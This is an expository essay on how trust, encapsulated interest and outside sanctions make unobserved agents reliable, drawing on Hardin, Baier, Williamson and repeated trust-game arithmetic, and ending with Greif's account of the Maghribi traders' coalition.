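# Institutions in place of trust: how outside sanctions make unobserved agents reliable

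## What is the difference between trusting an agent and relying on one?

People often depend on others to act for them. Patients follow prescriptions they cannot assess, shareholders leave a company to its managers, and merchants ship goods to partners in distant ports. Social scientists call the person or body that depends on another the *principal*, and the one that acts for it the *agent*. The agent may be a person, an organisation or, in recent work, an AI system.

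A principal can depend on an agent through trust or through an institution. When the principal trusts the agent, the agent cares about the principal's interests, often because the agent wants to keep the relationship going. An *institution* is a set of rules together with the people or bodies that apply them and attach consequences to conduct. For example, an auditor who can get a thief dismissed gives a bank clerk a reason to be honest with depositors whom the clerk has never met and does not care about. The depositors' money may be safe in either case, but for different reasons, and it stops being safe under different circumstances.

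### Why delegation is a problem

Delegation is difficult mainly because principals usually can't watch their agents. Nearly every job that one person does for another involves some *hidden action*, which is conduct by the agent that the principal can't observe, or can observe only with great effort or expense. A depositor, for example, sees the monthly statement but not what happens at the till. Principals can't reliably judge conduct by results either, since a careful doctor sometimes loses a patient and a careless one is sometimes lucky. The agent also doesn't bear the loss from misconduct and may even gain from it, as a clerk does by pocketing a deposit.

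The political theorist Russell Hardin (2004), in *Internet Capital*, traces the problem to the division of labour. People need doctors, lawyers and officials because they lack those professionals' knowledge, which also leaves them unable to judge the work. Hardin remarks that students at the universities where he taught often could not tell whether a teacher was competent, though they could judge how much the teacher had moved or entertained them.

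A principal has to worry about whether the agent is both able and willing to do the job. Trust and sanctions mainly concern willingness.

### Trust as encapsulated interest

Hardin treats trust as a three-part relation, in which A trusts B to do X. In *Trust in Society*, the sociologist Karen Cook says she might trust someone to manage her money, handle her mail and perhaps feed her cat while she is on holiday, but not trust the same person with her car or her child. "A trusts B" is therefore shorthand for a list of things A trusts B to do.

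According to Hardin (2002), in *Trust and Trustworthiness*, one of the most common reasons for A to trust B to do X is that B values their relationship and wants it to continue, which gives B its own reasons to take A's interests into account. This account is called *encapsulated interest* because, in Hardin's words, "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests".

Suppose Ann goes abroad for a month and leaves £5,000 in cash with her friend Ben. Ben would like to keep the money, but he also wants to stay friends with Ann, and he knows the friendship would end if he spent it. Ann's interest in getting her money back has therefore become one of Ben's interests too, which Hardin calls encapsulated interest. Because Ann knows how much Ben values her friendship, she can expect him to return the money. Encapsulation gives Ben a strong interest in doing so but doesn't guarantee that he will,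 and Hardin is explicit that trusting someone doesn't require believing they will never fail.

Ben's wish to keep Ann as a friend secures the money, so anything that weakens or outweighs that wish puts the money at risk. They might quarrel, or Ben might be about to emigrate. The sum might be too large for any friendship to secure. Hardin asks, for example, who you would sell your house to if the buyer were to pay monthly for twenty years under a contract that couldn't be legally enforced. Ben might also see a way to take the cash and blame a burglar.

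Hidden action is a problem for trust as well as for institutions. In Cook's account, one person may take another's interests into account because they identify with that person and value their welfare highly, as a mother does with a child, or simply because they want the relationship to last. In the burglar story, if Ben cares about Ann's welfare, he has a reason to leave the cash alone even when she could never find out. But if he only wants to keep her friendship, he has no such reason, because a theft she blames on a burglar won't damage it.

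The trust game, a standard laboratory exercise, makes it possible to calculate how much future dealings must matter before a self-interested person has reason to be reliable. The philosopher Paul Faulkner (2017), in *The Problem of Trust*, describes a version in which an investor has £100 and may send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter quadruples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee may return some of it or keep it all. If the investor sends everything and the trustee splits the £400, each ends up with £200. When strangers play only once, a self-interested trustee has no reason to return anything.

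Now the same pair plays repeatedly. The investor gets a fresh £100 each round, each round is followed by another with probability *p*, and the investor never sends anything again after a betrayal. A trustee who always shares can expect 200 + 200*p* + 200*p*² + …, which comes to 200/(1 − *p*) pounds. A trustee who keeps everything gets £400 and then nothing. Sharing earns at least as much as keeping everything if 200/(1 − *p*) is at least 400, which means *p* must be at least one half.

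If both players can foresee the last round, the incentive to cooperate disappears. The trustee will keep the money in that round, so the investor sends nothing. The round before it then becomes the last one that matters, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Faulkner argues against Hardin that encapsulated interest fails wherever a dealing is one-off or has a known end. He also reports that people generally cooperate in one-off trust games, so the prospect of future dealings can't be their only motive. Hardin accepts that trust can also rest on a person's moral commitments or character, though he thinks encapsulated interest is far more common.

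Trust requires more than B's interests happening to match A's. Hardin's example is Immanuel Kant. In Faulkner's retelling, Kant's walks were so punctual that his neighbours could rely on him as they would on a clock. They did not trust him to pass the window at eight, because he did not take their interests into account when he decided to go out. If he had come to prefer nine o'clock, their wish to know the time would have given him no reason to keep to eight.

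Ann's money can be safe in the same accidental way. Suppose Ben keeps it in a safe with his watch collection, and locks the safe every night to protect the watches. Ann loses nothing while the watches are there, but once Ben sells them he may stop locking the safe. If her interests carry no weight with him, her £5,000 gives him no reason to start again. We can tell encapsulation from coincidence by asking what B would do if B's other interests changed and A's stayed the same.

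### Trust, trustworthiness and reliability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry *Trust*, classes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. Ann's trust is her attitude to Ben. Ben's *trustworthiness* is whatever it is in him that makes the attitude justified. Either can exist without the other: Ann may trust a swindler, and she may refuse to leave money with someone who would have guarded it faithfully. *Reliability* is wider than trustworthiness, since a reliable agent does what the principal depends on from whatever motive. Kant was reliable. (Philosophers disagree about which motives trustworthiness requires, and some object that Hardin's own account describes only reliability.)

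Cook says perhaps the most common flaw in the literature is the failure to distinguish trust from trustworthiness, and this confusion has practical consequences. If people in a town have stopped lending to each other, a campaign to make them more trusting helps only if the borrowers repay, and otherwise more lenders lose their money. The introduction to *Whom Can We Trust?*, a volume from the Russell Sage Foundation's research programme on trust, notes that the people who victimise immigrants are often fellow nationals whom the newcomers depend on and at first believed trustworthy. More trust would not have helped these immigrants.

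### An interest imposed from outside

Suppose that Ann takes her £5,000 to a bank instead. The clerk who counts it has no friendship with her to lose and may never see her again. But an auditor compares the clerk's till with the records, the bank dismisses clerks who steal, and a court can send them to prison. Together they give the clerk an *imposed interest*, a reason to behave well that a third party creates and that does not depend on whether the clerk values Ann. They do this through *sanctions*, which are penalties (such as a prison term) or withheld rewards (such as a promotion) that follow detected misconduct.

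Ann's money would be just as safe if she quarreled with the clerk. The clerk would lose the motive not to steal if something broke the link between theft and punishment. The bank might stop its audits, the clerk might learn to falsify the records or plan to flee the country before the next audit, or the auditor might take a share. Otherwise, the auditor does not have to stand at the counter all day. The clerk only has to believe that discovery is likely enough, and the penalty severe enough, that stealing isn't worth the risk.

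Sanctions can also come from sources other than courts and employers. Faulkner counts ostracism and the loss of a good name as informal sanctions, alongside formal ones such as fines, imprisonment and the loss of a professional's right to practise. Hardin adds milder forms of third-party help, such as a neighbour vouching for a plumber, a professional body testing its members' competence, or someone more or less guaranteeing the performance of a person whom the principal is in no position to trust. A competence test addresses ability, which the threat of punishment does little to improve.

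Some cases lie between Ben and the clerk. Hardin cites John Wanamaker, who advertised that his Philadelphia department store would give a full refund on anything customers returned, at a time when virtually all other sellers left the risk with the buyer. Wanamaker wanted customers to come back, so he had an interest in treating them well. That interest came from his customers as a group, and losing any one of them would not have ended it, so it was much more impersonal than Ben's. Hardin says that trust is not an issue in his own dealings with shops.

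Hardin uses an extreme case to mark the limit of the concept. Ann points a gun at a man who is holding her £5,000 and tells him to put it on the table. He does so because he is afraid of being shot, and that motive lasts as long as the gun is loaded, pointed at him and held by someone who is paying attention. Hardin thinks it pointless to speak of trust here, because there is next to no risk that the man will default. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2004) reads the example the same way in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, where he says Ann is so certain of the man's interests that trust becomes irrelevant.

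The gun and the audit both work through fear of a penalty, but with the gun, Ann enforces the penalty herself and has to watch the man the whole time, so he can't do anything unobserved. Nobody could run a bank this way. The clerk spends most of the day unobserved and Ann risks some loss, so it is much less clear whether the word "trust" applies to her dealings with the clerk.

### Trust as one source of cooperation among several

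Cook, Hardin and the political scientist Margaret Levi (2005) build on these distinctions in *Cooperation Without Trust?*, arguing that trust is only one source of cooperation, and often not the best. For example, business partners can trade without trusting each other because the state will enforce the contract. An employer who monitors a worker can give that worker great responsibility without trust. Professional societies regulate their own members, firms design managers' pay to steer what managers do, and people in a small community keep agreements because they fear for their reputations.

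Cook and colleagues go further and argue that distrust can be useful. People who distrust each other look for ways to reduce their risks, and some build institutions in the process. The founders of the United States distrusted government, so they designed checks and balances that make officials answerable. Cook and colleagues consider such mechanisms generally more dependable than simple faith in others' trustworthiness.

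This goes against a long tradition in political science. Farrell's *The Political Economy of Trust* traces it from Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba's *The Civic Culture* (1963) through Ronald Inglehart to Robert Putnam. Its scholars hold that countries are likely to succeed politically and economically if their citizens are broadly disposed to trust one another, and likely to do poorly if not. If they are right, the decline in trust that surveys have recorded in the United States is alarming.

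Those surveys typically ask whether other people can be trusted in general, without specifying B or X. Farrell objects that trust usually concerns specific people and matters, so the answers are a doubtful guide to how people behave. Someone who tells an interviewer that most people can't be trusted may still leave £5,000 with Ben.

Cause and effect are also in dispute. Putnam's argument centers on civic associations, which he thinks support good government. The introduction to *Whom Can We Trust?* accepts that there is some evidence that dense associational life and effective government go together, but finds no clear causal link and gives the state a larger role. A state that enforces the law fairly protects people and their exchanges, so strangers can start with small risks, learn about each other, and turn to the law if an exchange goes badly. Personal trust may be as much a result of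 this order as its foundation. Simpson (2024), in *Trust and the Rule of Law*, also distinguishes the two, arguing that publicly known and enforced rules make relationships reasonably predictable, but that this predictability is not yet a culture of trust.

The examples in *Cooperation Without Trust?* are strong evidence against the claim that cooperation *requires* trust, because a single working market among mutually suspicious traders would be enough to refute it. The examples can't show how much cooperation would survive if trust disappeared altogether, and Cook and colleagues don't claim that all of it would. They describe trust as a possible complement to governing institutions, and *Whom Can We Trust?* warns that deep and widespread distrust of government can undermine those institutions. Hardin applied the argument to government in a later article. In a reply to that article, *Trust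 without knowledge?*, Möllering (2013) agrees that trust in government may be overrated but thinks it an overstatement to call such trust impossible or unnecessary.

The three also define their central term loosely. Woodruff (2008), in a *Book review* of the volume, quotes their definition: trust exists when one person thinks that the other "has incentive to act in his or her interest", or an incentive to take that interest to heart. Woodruff doubts that incentives can make anyone take another person's interest to heart. The first part of the definition raises a different problem, because it fits the audited clerk, who has an excellent incentive to look after Ann's money, as Ann knows. On Hardin's narrower wording, which requires B to value the relationship with A, she does not trust the clerk. The thesis depends on the narrower wording, because if any incentive to serve someone's interest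 were enough for trust, contracts under threat of a lawsuit and work under an employer's eye would be cases of trust, and very little cooperation would count as cooperation without trust.

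## Does an agent held by sanctions count as trusted?

Ann has left £5,000 with Ben, who wants to stay friends with her, and another £5,000 at a bank, where the clerk fears the auditor. Most people would say that she trusts Ben. Scholars disagree about whether she trusts the clerk, and some doubt that she trusts even Ben. The disagreement is partly about what "trust" means, but it is also about why agents behave well, and so when we should expect them to stop.

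A shop such as Wanamaker's is a third case, because its owner has no auditor to fear and no friendship to lose. Hardin doesn't count his dealings with shops as trust. He explains them entirely by competence, including the competence to see that a shop needs repeat customers. He sees a shop's reputation as a forecast about its interests, not a judgment of its character. Hardin finds cooperation in four settings: between close friends or relatives, in small communities with strong norms, in networks of people who exchange favours, and in exchanges that institutions protect. He thinks trust is fundamentally important only among the friends and relatives and in the networks.

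### Trust and assurance

*Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (Yamagishi and Yamagishi, 1994) uses "trust" more narrowly than Hardin does. Ann has *assurance* about a partner when she sees that the partner's incentives lead to cooperation. She has trust when her information about the partner is incomplete and she tends to read it favourably. Her confidence in the clerk and the shop is therefore assurance, and she needn't think well of either.

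Trust of this sort, an inclination to think well of strangers, helps people leave safe relationships. A manufacturer who has bought from one supplier for twenty years can count on that supplier, who would lose the business by cheating. But staying means passing up better offers from strangers, and the manufacturer loses more by staying as those offers improve.

The authors assumed that such committed relationships play a larger part in Japanese society than in American, and predicted that Americans would be more trusting. Their survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents supported most of their predictions. The Americans were more trusting of people in general, considered reputation more important, and rated themselves as more honest and fair. The Japanese considered personal relations more useful in dealing with others. On this reading, lower general trust in Japan doesn't show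 that Japanese partners are unreliable, because people who deal mainly with assured partners have less need of general trust. But the survey didn't test the starting assumption about the two societies, and Farrell's doubt about questions on trust in general applies here too.

Krockow, Takezawa and colleagues (2018), in *Commitment-enhancing tools in Centipede games*, studied choices instead of opinions. They recruited 60 Japanese students at Hokkaido University and 54 European students at the University of Leicester. In the Centipede game, two players take turns to continue or stop, for at most eight turns. Continuing costs the player who does it 5 units and gives the other player 11. At the eighth turn the player gets 32 units by stopping and 27 by continuing, so a self-interested player stops. The other player can foresee this, and at the seventh turn would get 29 by stopping but only 24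 by continuing. The same reasoning runs back to the first turn, as it does in a repeated trust game with a known last round. (Real players often continue anyway.)

Some of the students could buy a device that made defecting costly for them. In one version, a buyer who later stopped the game had to give the other player 7 units. At the seventh turn, the buyer would get 22 by stopping and 24 by continuing, which reverses the incentive to stop. Another version took 7 units from the buyer in every case and refunded them if the other player stopped, which produces the same payoffs. Each student played twenty rounds and was randomly and anonymously paired again for each one.

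The Japanese students cooperated longer and bought more of these devices than the European students, which fits a preference for assured dealings. Buying them was associated with more cooperation in both groups, although the most cooperative students may also have been the most likely to buy. When a partner declined to buy, the Japanese students cooperated less in that game, apparently because they took the refusal as a sign of bad intentions. The comparison between countries is fairly weak evidence about culture because it rests on one university in each place, and women made up 44 of the 54 European students but only 25 of the 60 Japanese.

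The concept of assurance is a problem for Hardin. In his version, Ann judges Ben by Ben's incentives, so on the Yamagishis' definition she has assurance about Ben as well as about the clerk. Krockow and colleagues remark in a footnote that assurance seems related to Hardin's encapsulated interest.

### Calculated reliance in business

The economist Oliver Williamson goes further and would remove the word "trust" from business altogether. His 1993 article *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* discusses a famous loan, which is retold in Cohen's *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents* (2014). A Norwegian shipowner needed money to pay an Amsterdam shipyard for repairs. He telephoned Hambros, a London merchant bank, and a manager there agreed to lend him £200,000 without a contract or any other paperwork.

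The sociologist James Coleman called this a clear case of trust, but explained it as a bet. A rational lender takes the bet if

*p*/(1 − *p*) > *L*/*G*,

where *p* is the chance of repayment, *L* is the amount the lender would lose and *G* is the amount the lender would gain. Suppose Hambros stood to gain £20,000 from the loan and from later business. *L*/*G* is then 10, and the bank should lend if the chance of repayment is above 10/11, or about 91%. Williamson accepts this kind of explanation and concludes that Coleman's other one is redundant. The bank knew the shipowner better than its rivals did and had the best prospect of future business with him, so "invoking trust merely muddies the waters".

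Williamson calls a dealing calculative if the parties know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, take precautions that are worth their cost, go ahead only if they expect a net gain, and choose the partner who offers the largest one. Personal trust means not monitoring the other person, being disposed to forgive, and treating the relationship as all or nothing. He reserves it for family, friends and lovers. This fits his general view of economic agents, whose behaviour *Opportunism and its Critics* (Williamson, 1993) describes as "self-interest seeking with guile". By his standard, Ann trusts neither the clerk nor the shop. She trusts Ben only if she hasn't calculated what she can expect to gain by relying on him, and Hardin's version of Ann, who estimates how much Ben values her friendship, has done part of that calculation.

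The sociologist Lucien Karpik (2014) objects that Williamson confuses calculation with judgement. Two parties can calculate in Williamson's sense only if they observe the same world and reckon in the same terms. The Hambros manager had an opinion of the shipowner who telephoned him, but no table of default rates from which to calculate the risk. Reich-Graefe (2014), in *Calculative trust*, argues against Williamson that trust is inescapably calculative.

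Cohen's reply seems better. He separates what trusting is from why someone does it, and defines trusting as relying on another's commitment. A firm that drops its usual contract because its partner stands to make a large profit is making a bet. If it drops the contract because the partner has given its word, it is trusting, even if it first worked out that the partner's word could be relied on. An observer would see the same transaction in both cases. But Cohen agrees with Williamson that a firm isn't trusting to the extent that it counts on a contract or penalty to compel its partner. So on Cohen's account too, Ann doesn't trust the clerk unless she also counts on some commitment the clerk has made.

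The legal scholar Richard Craswell, whom Karpik quotes, thought that analysts could ignore such differences. If people always do what a calculating person would do, the calculative theory explains their conduct more simply, and analysts need not consider what people are thinking. But the conduct is not always the same. When cheating becomes more profitable, a firm that relies on its partner's profits will fare differently from one that relies on its partner's word.

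### Trust in institutions and systems

Other sociologists accept that trust can rest on institutions. Lynne Zucker (1986), who studied the American economy between 1840 and 1920, distinguished three kinds of trust, based on past dealings, shared background, and institutions such as professional licensing. Niklas Luhmann wrote of *system trust*. For example, people who accept banknotes count on the monetary system to keep working, and they don't need to know anyone who runs it.

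Luhmann's usage conflicts with Hardin's less than it first appears to. Ann can trust the banking system in Luhmann's sense without trusting the clerk in Hardin's. But trusting the system gives her no information about the clerk's motives, so it doesn't help her predict what the clerk would do if the system broke down.

An institution can also give people information about an agent. For example, a doctor's licence may show Ann that the doctor takes professional commitments seriously. If she relies on those commitments, she trusts the doctor in Cohen's sense, and her reason for trusting comes from an institution. She doesn't trust the doctor in this sense if she relies only on the licensing board's power to strike the doctor off.

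In *Constructing Mid-Range Theories of Trust*, Farrell defines institutions as rules that shape behaviour by giving people information about the likely social consequences of their actions. People who know the rules can work out how others are likely to behave, and so whom to trust. But in *The Political Economy of Trust*, Farrell criticises colleagues who equate trust with the expectations that institutions produce. He argues that if institutional incentives explained everything an agent did, there would be little left for the word "trust" to describe.

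Farrell applies his theory to makers of packaging machines in Emilia-Romagna and of machine tools in Baden-Württemberg, two regions known for close cooperation between small firms. He also applies it to the Sicilian Mafia, whose members have to consider whether a friend is luring them to a secluded spot to strangle them. The same ways of forming expectations and passing on information that support trust among the firms can help spread distrust among the mafiosi. Someone who understands the local rules may learn from them whom to avoid.

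### Goodwill and the wish for a good opinion

Philosophers have mostly distinguished trust from mere reliance by the agent's motive. In *Trust and Antitrust*, Annette Baier (1986) imagines that someone has poisoned the food in a local shop. The neighbours may have to keep buying there, and they may count on a new security guard to frighten the poisoner off. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," she writes. For Baier, trust is reliance on another person's goodwill, so its failure can be a betrayal. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed if he had slept in one morning, but he would not have let them down.

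On Baier's account, Ann trusts Ben if she relies on his affection for her, but not if she relies only on his wish to keep being invited to her dinner parties. Relying on a clerk who thinks only of the auditor isn't trust either. Baier says that customers can rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profits and also trust the shopkeeper not to want them harmed, at least while that goodwill doesn't reduce profits.

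An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that encapsulated interest leaves out why someone values a relationship. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well because he wants them to stay so that he can daydream about having sex with them. He values these relationships and looks after enough of the women's interests to preserve them, so he is trustworthy by Hardin's definition, though the women would disagree if they knew his reason.

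The goodwill account of trust also has problems. People seem to trust strangers without supposing that the strangers feel any goodwill, and a confidence trickster relies on a victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Karen Jones first tried to repair the account by adding that people who trust expect the other person to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them, but she later gave it up. Goodwill covers too few cases if it means friendly feeling, and it becomes "a meaningless catchall" if it means any positive motive. Feeling betrayed is also a poor guide to whether the agent had goodwill. A swindler's victims feel betrayed although the swindler never wished them well, so the feeling reflects what they believed about the swindler.

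Philip Pettit's *The Cunning of Trust* (1995) relies on a more ordinary motive, the desire to be thought well of. When Ann hands Ben her cash, she shows that she thinks him reliable, and he can keep her good opinion by returning the money. This doesn't require affection or any further dealings. A stranger on a train may watch a bag faithfully just to be thought well of for a few minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Pettit when discussing parents who lend a teenager the family car, half expecting trouble but hoping that their trust will lead the teenager to behave more responsibly.

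The motive Pettit describes is self-regarding, like Hardin's, but it depends on what the principal thinks of the agent. The clerk has this motive only if he cares what his customers think of him. If Ben can blame a burglar, he can spend the cash and still keep Ann's good opinion.

### Is encapsulated interest just another incentive?

So Ben is looking after himself as much as the clerk is. If losing Ann's friendship counts as a penalty, Hardin has to explain why that penalty supports trust and a prison sentence doesn't.

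The philosopher Lawrence Becker made a similar complaint, arguing that trust based on an estimate of someone's interests is ultimately indistinguishable from knowledge and power. Farrell replies that this oversimplifies, because people often have power over someone, or know that person's interests, without trust arising. This shows that power and knowledge aren't enough for trust, but not what else is present in Ben's case.

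Hardin's *Trust and Trustworthiness* adds to the difficulty by listing institutional constraints among the motives for being trustworthy, so the clerk seems to qualify. One way to read Hardin consistently is that many motives can make an agent trustworthy, but he reserves the word "trust" for reliance on one of them. His treatment of reputation is harder to defend. He says trust matters in networks, where reputation stands in for repeated dealing and helps to keep people honest, but is not an issue with a shop, whose reputation keeps it honest in much the same way. The difference seems to be one of degree, since no single customer matters much to a shop.

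One possible repair is to classify interests by where they come from. *Probing the links between trustworthiness, trust and emotion* sorts theories of trust this way, according to whether they point to constraints from outside the relationship, such as contracts and courts, an interest in continuing the relationship, or genuine concern for the other person. This classification separates Ben, whose interest comes from his relationship with Ann, from the clerk, whose interest comes from the bank.

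The repair works less well for cases in between. If the bank pays the clerk a bonus whenever depositors rate him highly, he cares what Ann thinks, but only because the bank pays him to. If all of Ben's friends would drop him for cheating Ann, third parties would be imposing the sanction, but they would be doing so because of a friendship.

Classifying by the source of an interest therefore works well for motives but poorly for people, who usually have several motives at once. A clerk who is honest only because of the auditor is reliable, but it is clearer not to say that Ann trusts him. Whether most other agents count as trusted depends on which of their motives would keep them reliable if circumstances changed.

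### Two tests

Suppose Ann's doctor has treated her for ten years. He likes her, wants to keep her as a patient, and knows she could sue him for malpractice. Late on a Friday, her blood test comes back with an ambiguous result. Following it up would take an hour, and he would like to go home.

One test is to imagine that patients have lost the right to sue, so the sanction is gone. Simpson supports this kind of test, arguing that trustworthy people would keep their commitments across a range of circumstances and that they reveal this only when breaking a commitment would benefit them. The Friday result suits the test because neglecting it would save the doctor an hour. If he follows it up only while Ann can sue, she has been relying on the law.

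Removing the threat of a lawsuit doesn't distinguish a doctor who wants to keep Ann as a patient from one who cares about her health, but other changes do. The table shows what the doctor would do if he had only one of the three motives.

| What changes | Only fears a lawsuit | Only wants to keep Ann as a patient | Only cares about Ann's health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Follows up | Follows up | Follows up |
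| Patients can no longer sue | Goes home | Follows up | Follows up |
| Ann is about to move abroad | Follows up | Goes home | Follows up |
| Nobody could ever learn that he saw the result | Goes home | Goes home | Follows up |

Craswell's argument fits the top row, where all three doctors behave alike. The real doctor has all three motives, so he may follow up the result even after the threat of a lawsuit is removed. That would show that his other motives are strong enough for an hour's work on a Friday, but they might not be enough for a more demanding task. The test also assumes that the threat did not change his other motives, and experiments in which sanctions were removed give some reason to doubt this.

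The other test is a situation that no rule foresaw. Baier thinks that trusting people nearly always means leaving something to their discretion. A reader of her article suggested a counterexample, a child sent to post an important letter in the box on the corner, who seems to have nothing to decide. Baier answered that surprises are common. The authorities in Washington, for example, once sealed the mailboxes on Inauguration Day as a security precaution, and a child with a letter would have had to decide what to do instead.

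Suppose Ann tells her doctor that she has started taking a herbal powder her sister brings from abroad. Nobody has studied it, and no guideline covers it. A doctor who only fears a lawsuit will choose whatever is easiest to defend later, perhaps telling her to stop and writing that down. A doctor who cares about her health may ring a toxicologist. A doctor who only wants to keep her as a patient might say the powder is harmless, because she would like to hear that and can't judge whether it's true. Encapsulated interest does badly here because Ann can reward the doctor only for what she can notice.

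The contrast is less sharp in practice. Besides applying specific rules, a court in a malpractice case can ask whether a doctor took reasonable care in a situation that nobody had foreseen, so a frightened doctor has some reason to think about the powder. Goodwill can also go too far. Baier's example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting. The doctor would make the same mistake if he telephoned Ann's sister to scold her.

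So Ann can trust her doctor and rely on the law at the same time, in different proportions for different tasks, though she will find it hard to tell what the proportions are. While she can sue, a doctor who merely feared a lawsuit would also handle her routine results carefully, so ten years of careful handling is weak evidence that her doctor cares about her. His call to the toxicologist, if she ever hears of it, is better evidence of his concern.

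## Why can trust not secure reliability among large numbers of people?

Ann knows much more about her doctor than about her pharmacist, the engineer who inspects the lift in her building, or the stranger who sold her a bicycle online. Hardin concludes that encapsulated interest cannot regulate our dealings with everyone, because nobody can keep up a relationship with everyone they depend on. Cook (2015), in *Institutions, Trust, and Social Order*, adds that people in a large organisation or community would need too much information to judge whom to trust, and often have too much at stake to rely on individual conduct.

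### Hume's two forms of order

Hardin takes his account of scale from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that small and large societies keep order in different ways. In Hume's example of a small society, an Indian tribe in North America, a man had little reason to take his neighbour's hut or bow because he already had his own. If he did, almost everyone would hear about it and might punish him. Hardin describes this society as "the monitoring of all by all", in contrast to the war of all against all that Thomas Hobbes imagined life without government to be.

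Such a society has rules about possession, exchange and promises, but no officials to enforce them. Each member gains by following the rules as long as the others follow them too. Hume did not expect anyone to follow the rules if others did not, because that person would be the "cully", or dupe, of their own integrity. In a large society, most people are strangers, and someone who breaks a promise to one of them can easily find another to deal with. Everyone would still be better off if everyone followed the rules, but Hume thought people would not follow them unless a government made them.

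Hardin treats this as an explanation of how order lasts at each scale, and leaves aside how small societies grew into large ones. (Hume himself supposed that the first governments arose to organise defence against outsiders.)

Of Hardin's four settings of cooperation, only close relationships and networks of favours rely mainly on trust. In small communities, people are reliable because their neighbours watch, scold and punish them. Villagers therefore already depend on sanctions from third parties, as a bank's customers do, although in a village everyone does the monitoring instead of specialised auditors. Hume's account is therefore not simply a story of trust giving way to government.

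That arrangement doesn't work for large groups. Hardin estimates that prehistoric groups had one or two hundred people. A group of 150 contains 11,175 pairs who might deal with each other, and a town of 10,000 contains almost 50 million. If the townspeople dealt only with those they know, they would miss most of the exchanges that make a town worth living in.

### What one partner's future business is worth

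A variation on the repeated trust game shows what happens to the incentive to be honest. Suppose that a trader earns 10 from each honest deal and can gain an extra 50 by cheating once. Each round leads to another with probability 0.9. If the trader meets the same partner every time, and that partner never deals with a cheat again, the future dealings at stake are worth

10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 10 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 90.

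Cheating gains 50 and loses 90, so honesty pays.

Now suppose the trader has a hundred partners who turn up at random, each appearing on average once in a hundred rounds. Future trade is still worth 90 in total, but trade with any one partner is worth only a hundredth of that, or 0.9. If only the victim reacts, the trader gains 50 by cheating and loses 0.9. Cheating would be profitable even with two equally frequent partners, since each would be worth only 45. The trader's motives and total future trade have not changed, but no single victim can withdraw enough of that trade to deter cheating.

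The incentive returns if every victim tells everyone else and everyone refuses to deal with a known cheat, because the trader again stands to lose 90. If only a share *r* of future partners have heard the news and refuse to deal, cheating costs the trader 90*r*. This is at least 50 when *r* is at least 5/9, so reports must reach at least about 56% of future partners.

However, this assumes that the trader cheats once and then deals honestly with everyone who hasn't heard. A trader who already has a bad reputation may as well keep cheating, which makes each uninformed partner worth 60 instead of 10. If further cheating doesn't spread the news any wider, always cheating is worth 60 + 540(1 − *r*), compared with 100 for always dealing honestly. To deter a habitual cheat, reports would have to reach partners in about 93% of cases.

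In a village, news of cheating spreads without anyone organising it, but in a city someone has to collect the reports, keep them and make them available to people who have never met the victim. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), the economist Michihiro Kandori worked out what strangers can achieve with and without such records.

Kandori showed that a community can sustain cooperation even if its members know only what has happened in their own dealings. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe the mechanism as contagion. Anyone who has met a cheat starts cheating others, who do the same, until cooperation collapses across the group. People stay honest to avoid setting this off. But according to *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990), Kandori also argued that such a system is "brittle", since even minor disturbances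 destroy honest trade. A larger group has more dealings, and so more misunderstandings that could start a collapse.

In Kandori's other result, each person carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community can achieve any outcome that benefits all its members by revising the labels according to fixed rules. Strangers can then punish the cheat instead of passing the penalty on to whomever they meet next. The rules must distinguish people who cheated from people who turned a cheat away, because both have failed to cooperate. Milgrom and colleagues cite Kandori's finding that traders in a simple game need to know at least two rounds of each partner's history.

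### The Maghribi traders

The economic historian Avner Greif argued that a real community had enforced honesty in roughly this way. The Maghribis were Jewish merchants, many with roots in North Africa, who traded across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (Greif 1989) drew on their documents, and *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif 1993) added a game-theoretic model. The documents come from the Cairo Geniza, a store in a synagogue at Fustat where people deposited old writings that might mention God. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents about the affairs of known traders, mostly letters between merchants and agents.

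A merchant in Fustat who shipped goods to Sicily needed an agent there to sell them, but could not see what price the agent got. The agent could report a lower price and pocket the difference, neglect the goods, or disappear with them. According to Greif, agents were mostly reliable because the merchants formed a *coalition*. They hired one another as agents and expected one another to shun any agent who had cheated a member. An agent who cheated one merchant therefore risked losing the business of the whole group.

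Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, argues that merchants can have a selfish reason to shun a capable agent who cheated someone else, even if they lost nothing themselves. If merchants expect one another to shun him, he has little business left to lose, so he would be more tempted than an agent in good standing to cheat his next employer. If they instead expect only the victim and the victim's close associates to react, he has as much to lose as any other agent, and other merchants have no reason to refuse him. Either expectation can sustain itself, and neither requires anyone to think that the agent has a bad character.

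The letters give some idea of how the sanction felt. Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem who was rumoured to have embezzled a Maghribi elder's money, complained that no one had been repudiated as much as he had and that a fellow trader was ashamed to receive his letters. Greif quotes the historian Jessica Goldberg's conclusion that Abūn managed to clear his name but had little success maintaining or extending his network. If she is right, the group could do lasting harm to an agent because of a rumour.

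Another trader, Khallūf ben Mūsā of Palermo, sold a colleague's pepper at a low price and later sold his own for more. He shared the gain with the colleague, although he had no legal duty to and was already planning to limit their dealings. He can't have done this just to preserve the relationship. Greif thinks he was protecting his reputation among the other traders.

Edwards and Ogilvie reject this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*. They argue that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used the legal system to enforce agreements with distant agents. They accept that some traders formed a web of trusted associates, which helped enforce agreements informally. In their reading, Abūn's accusers spoke in a court of law, and Khallūf shared the money to avoid complications in ending a partnership, though the partnership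 later led to litigation anyway.

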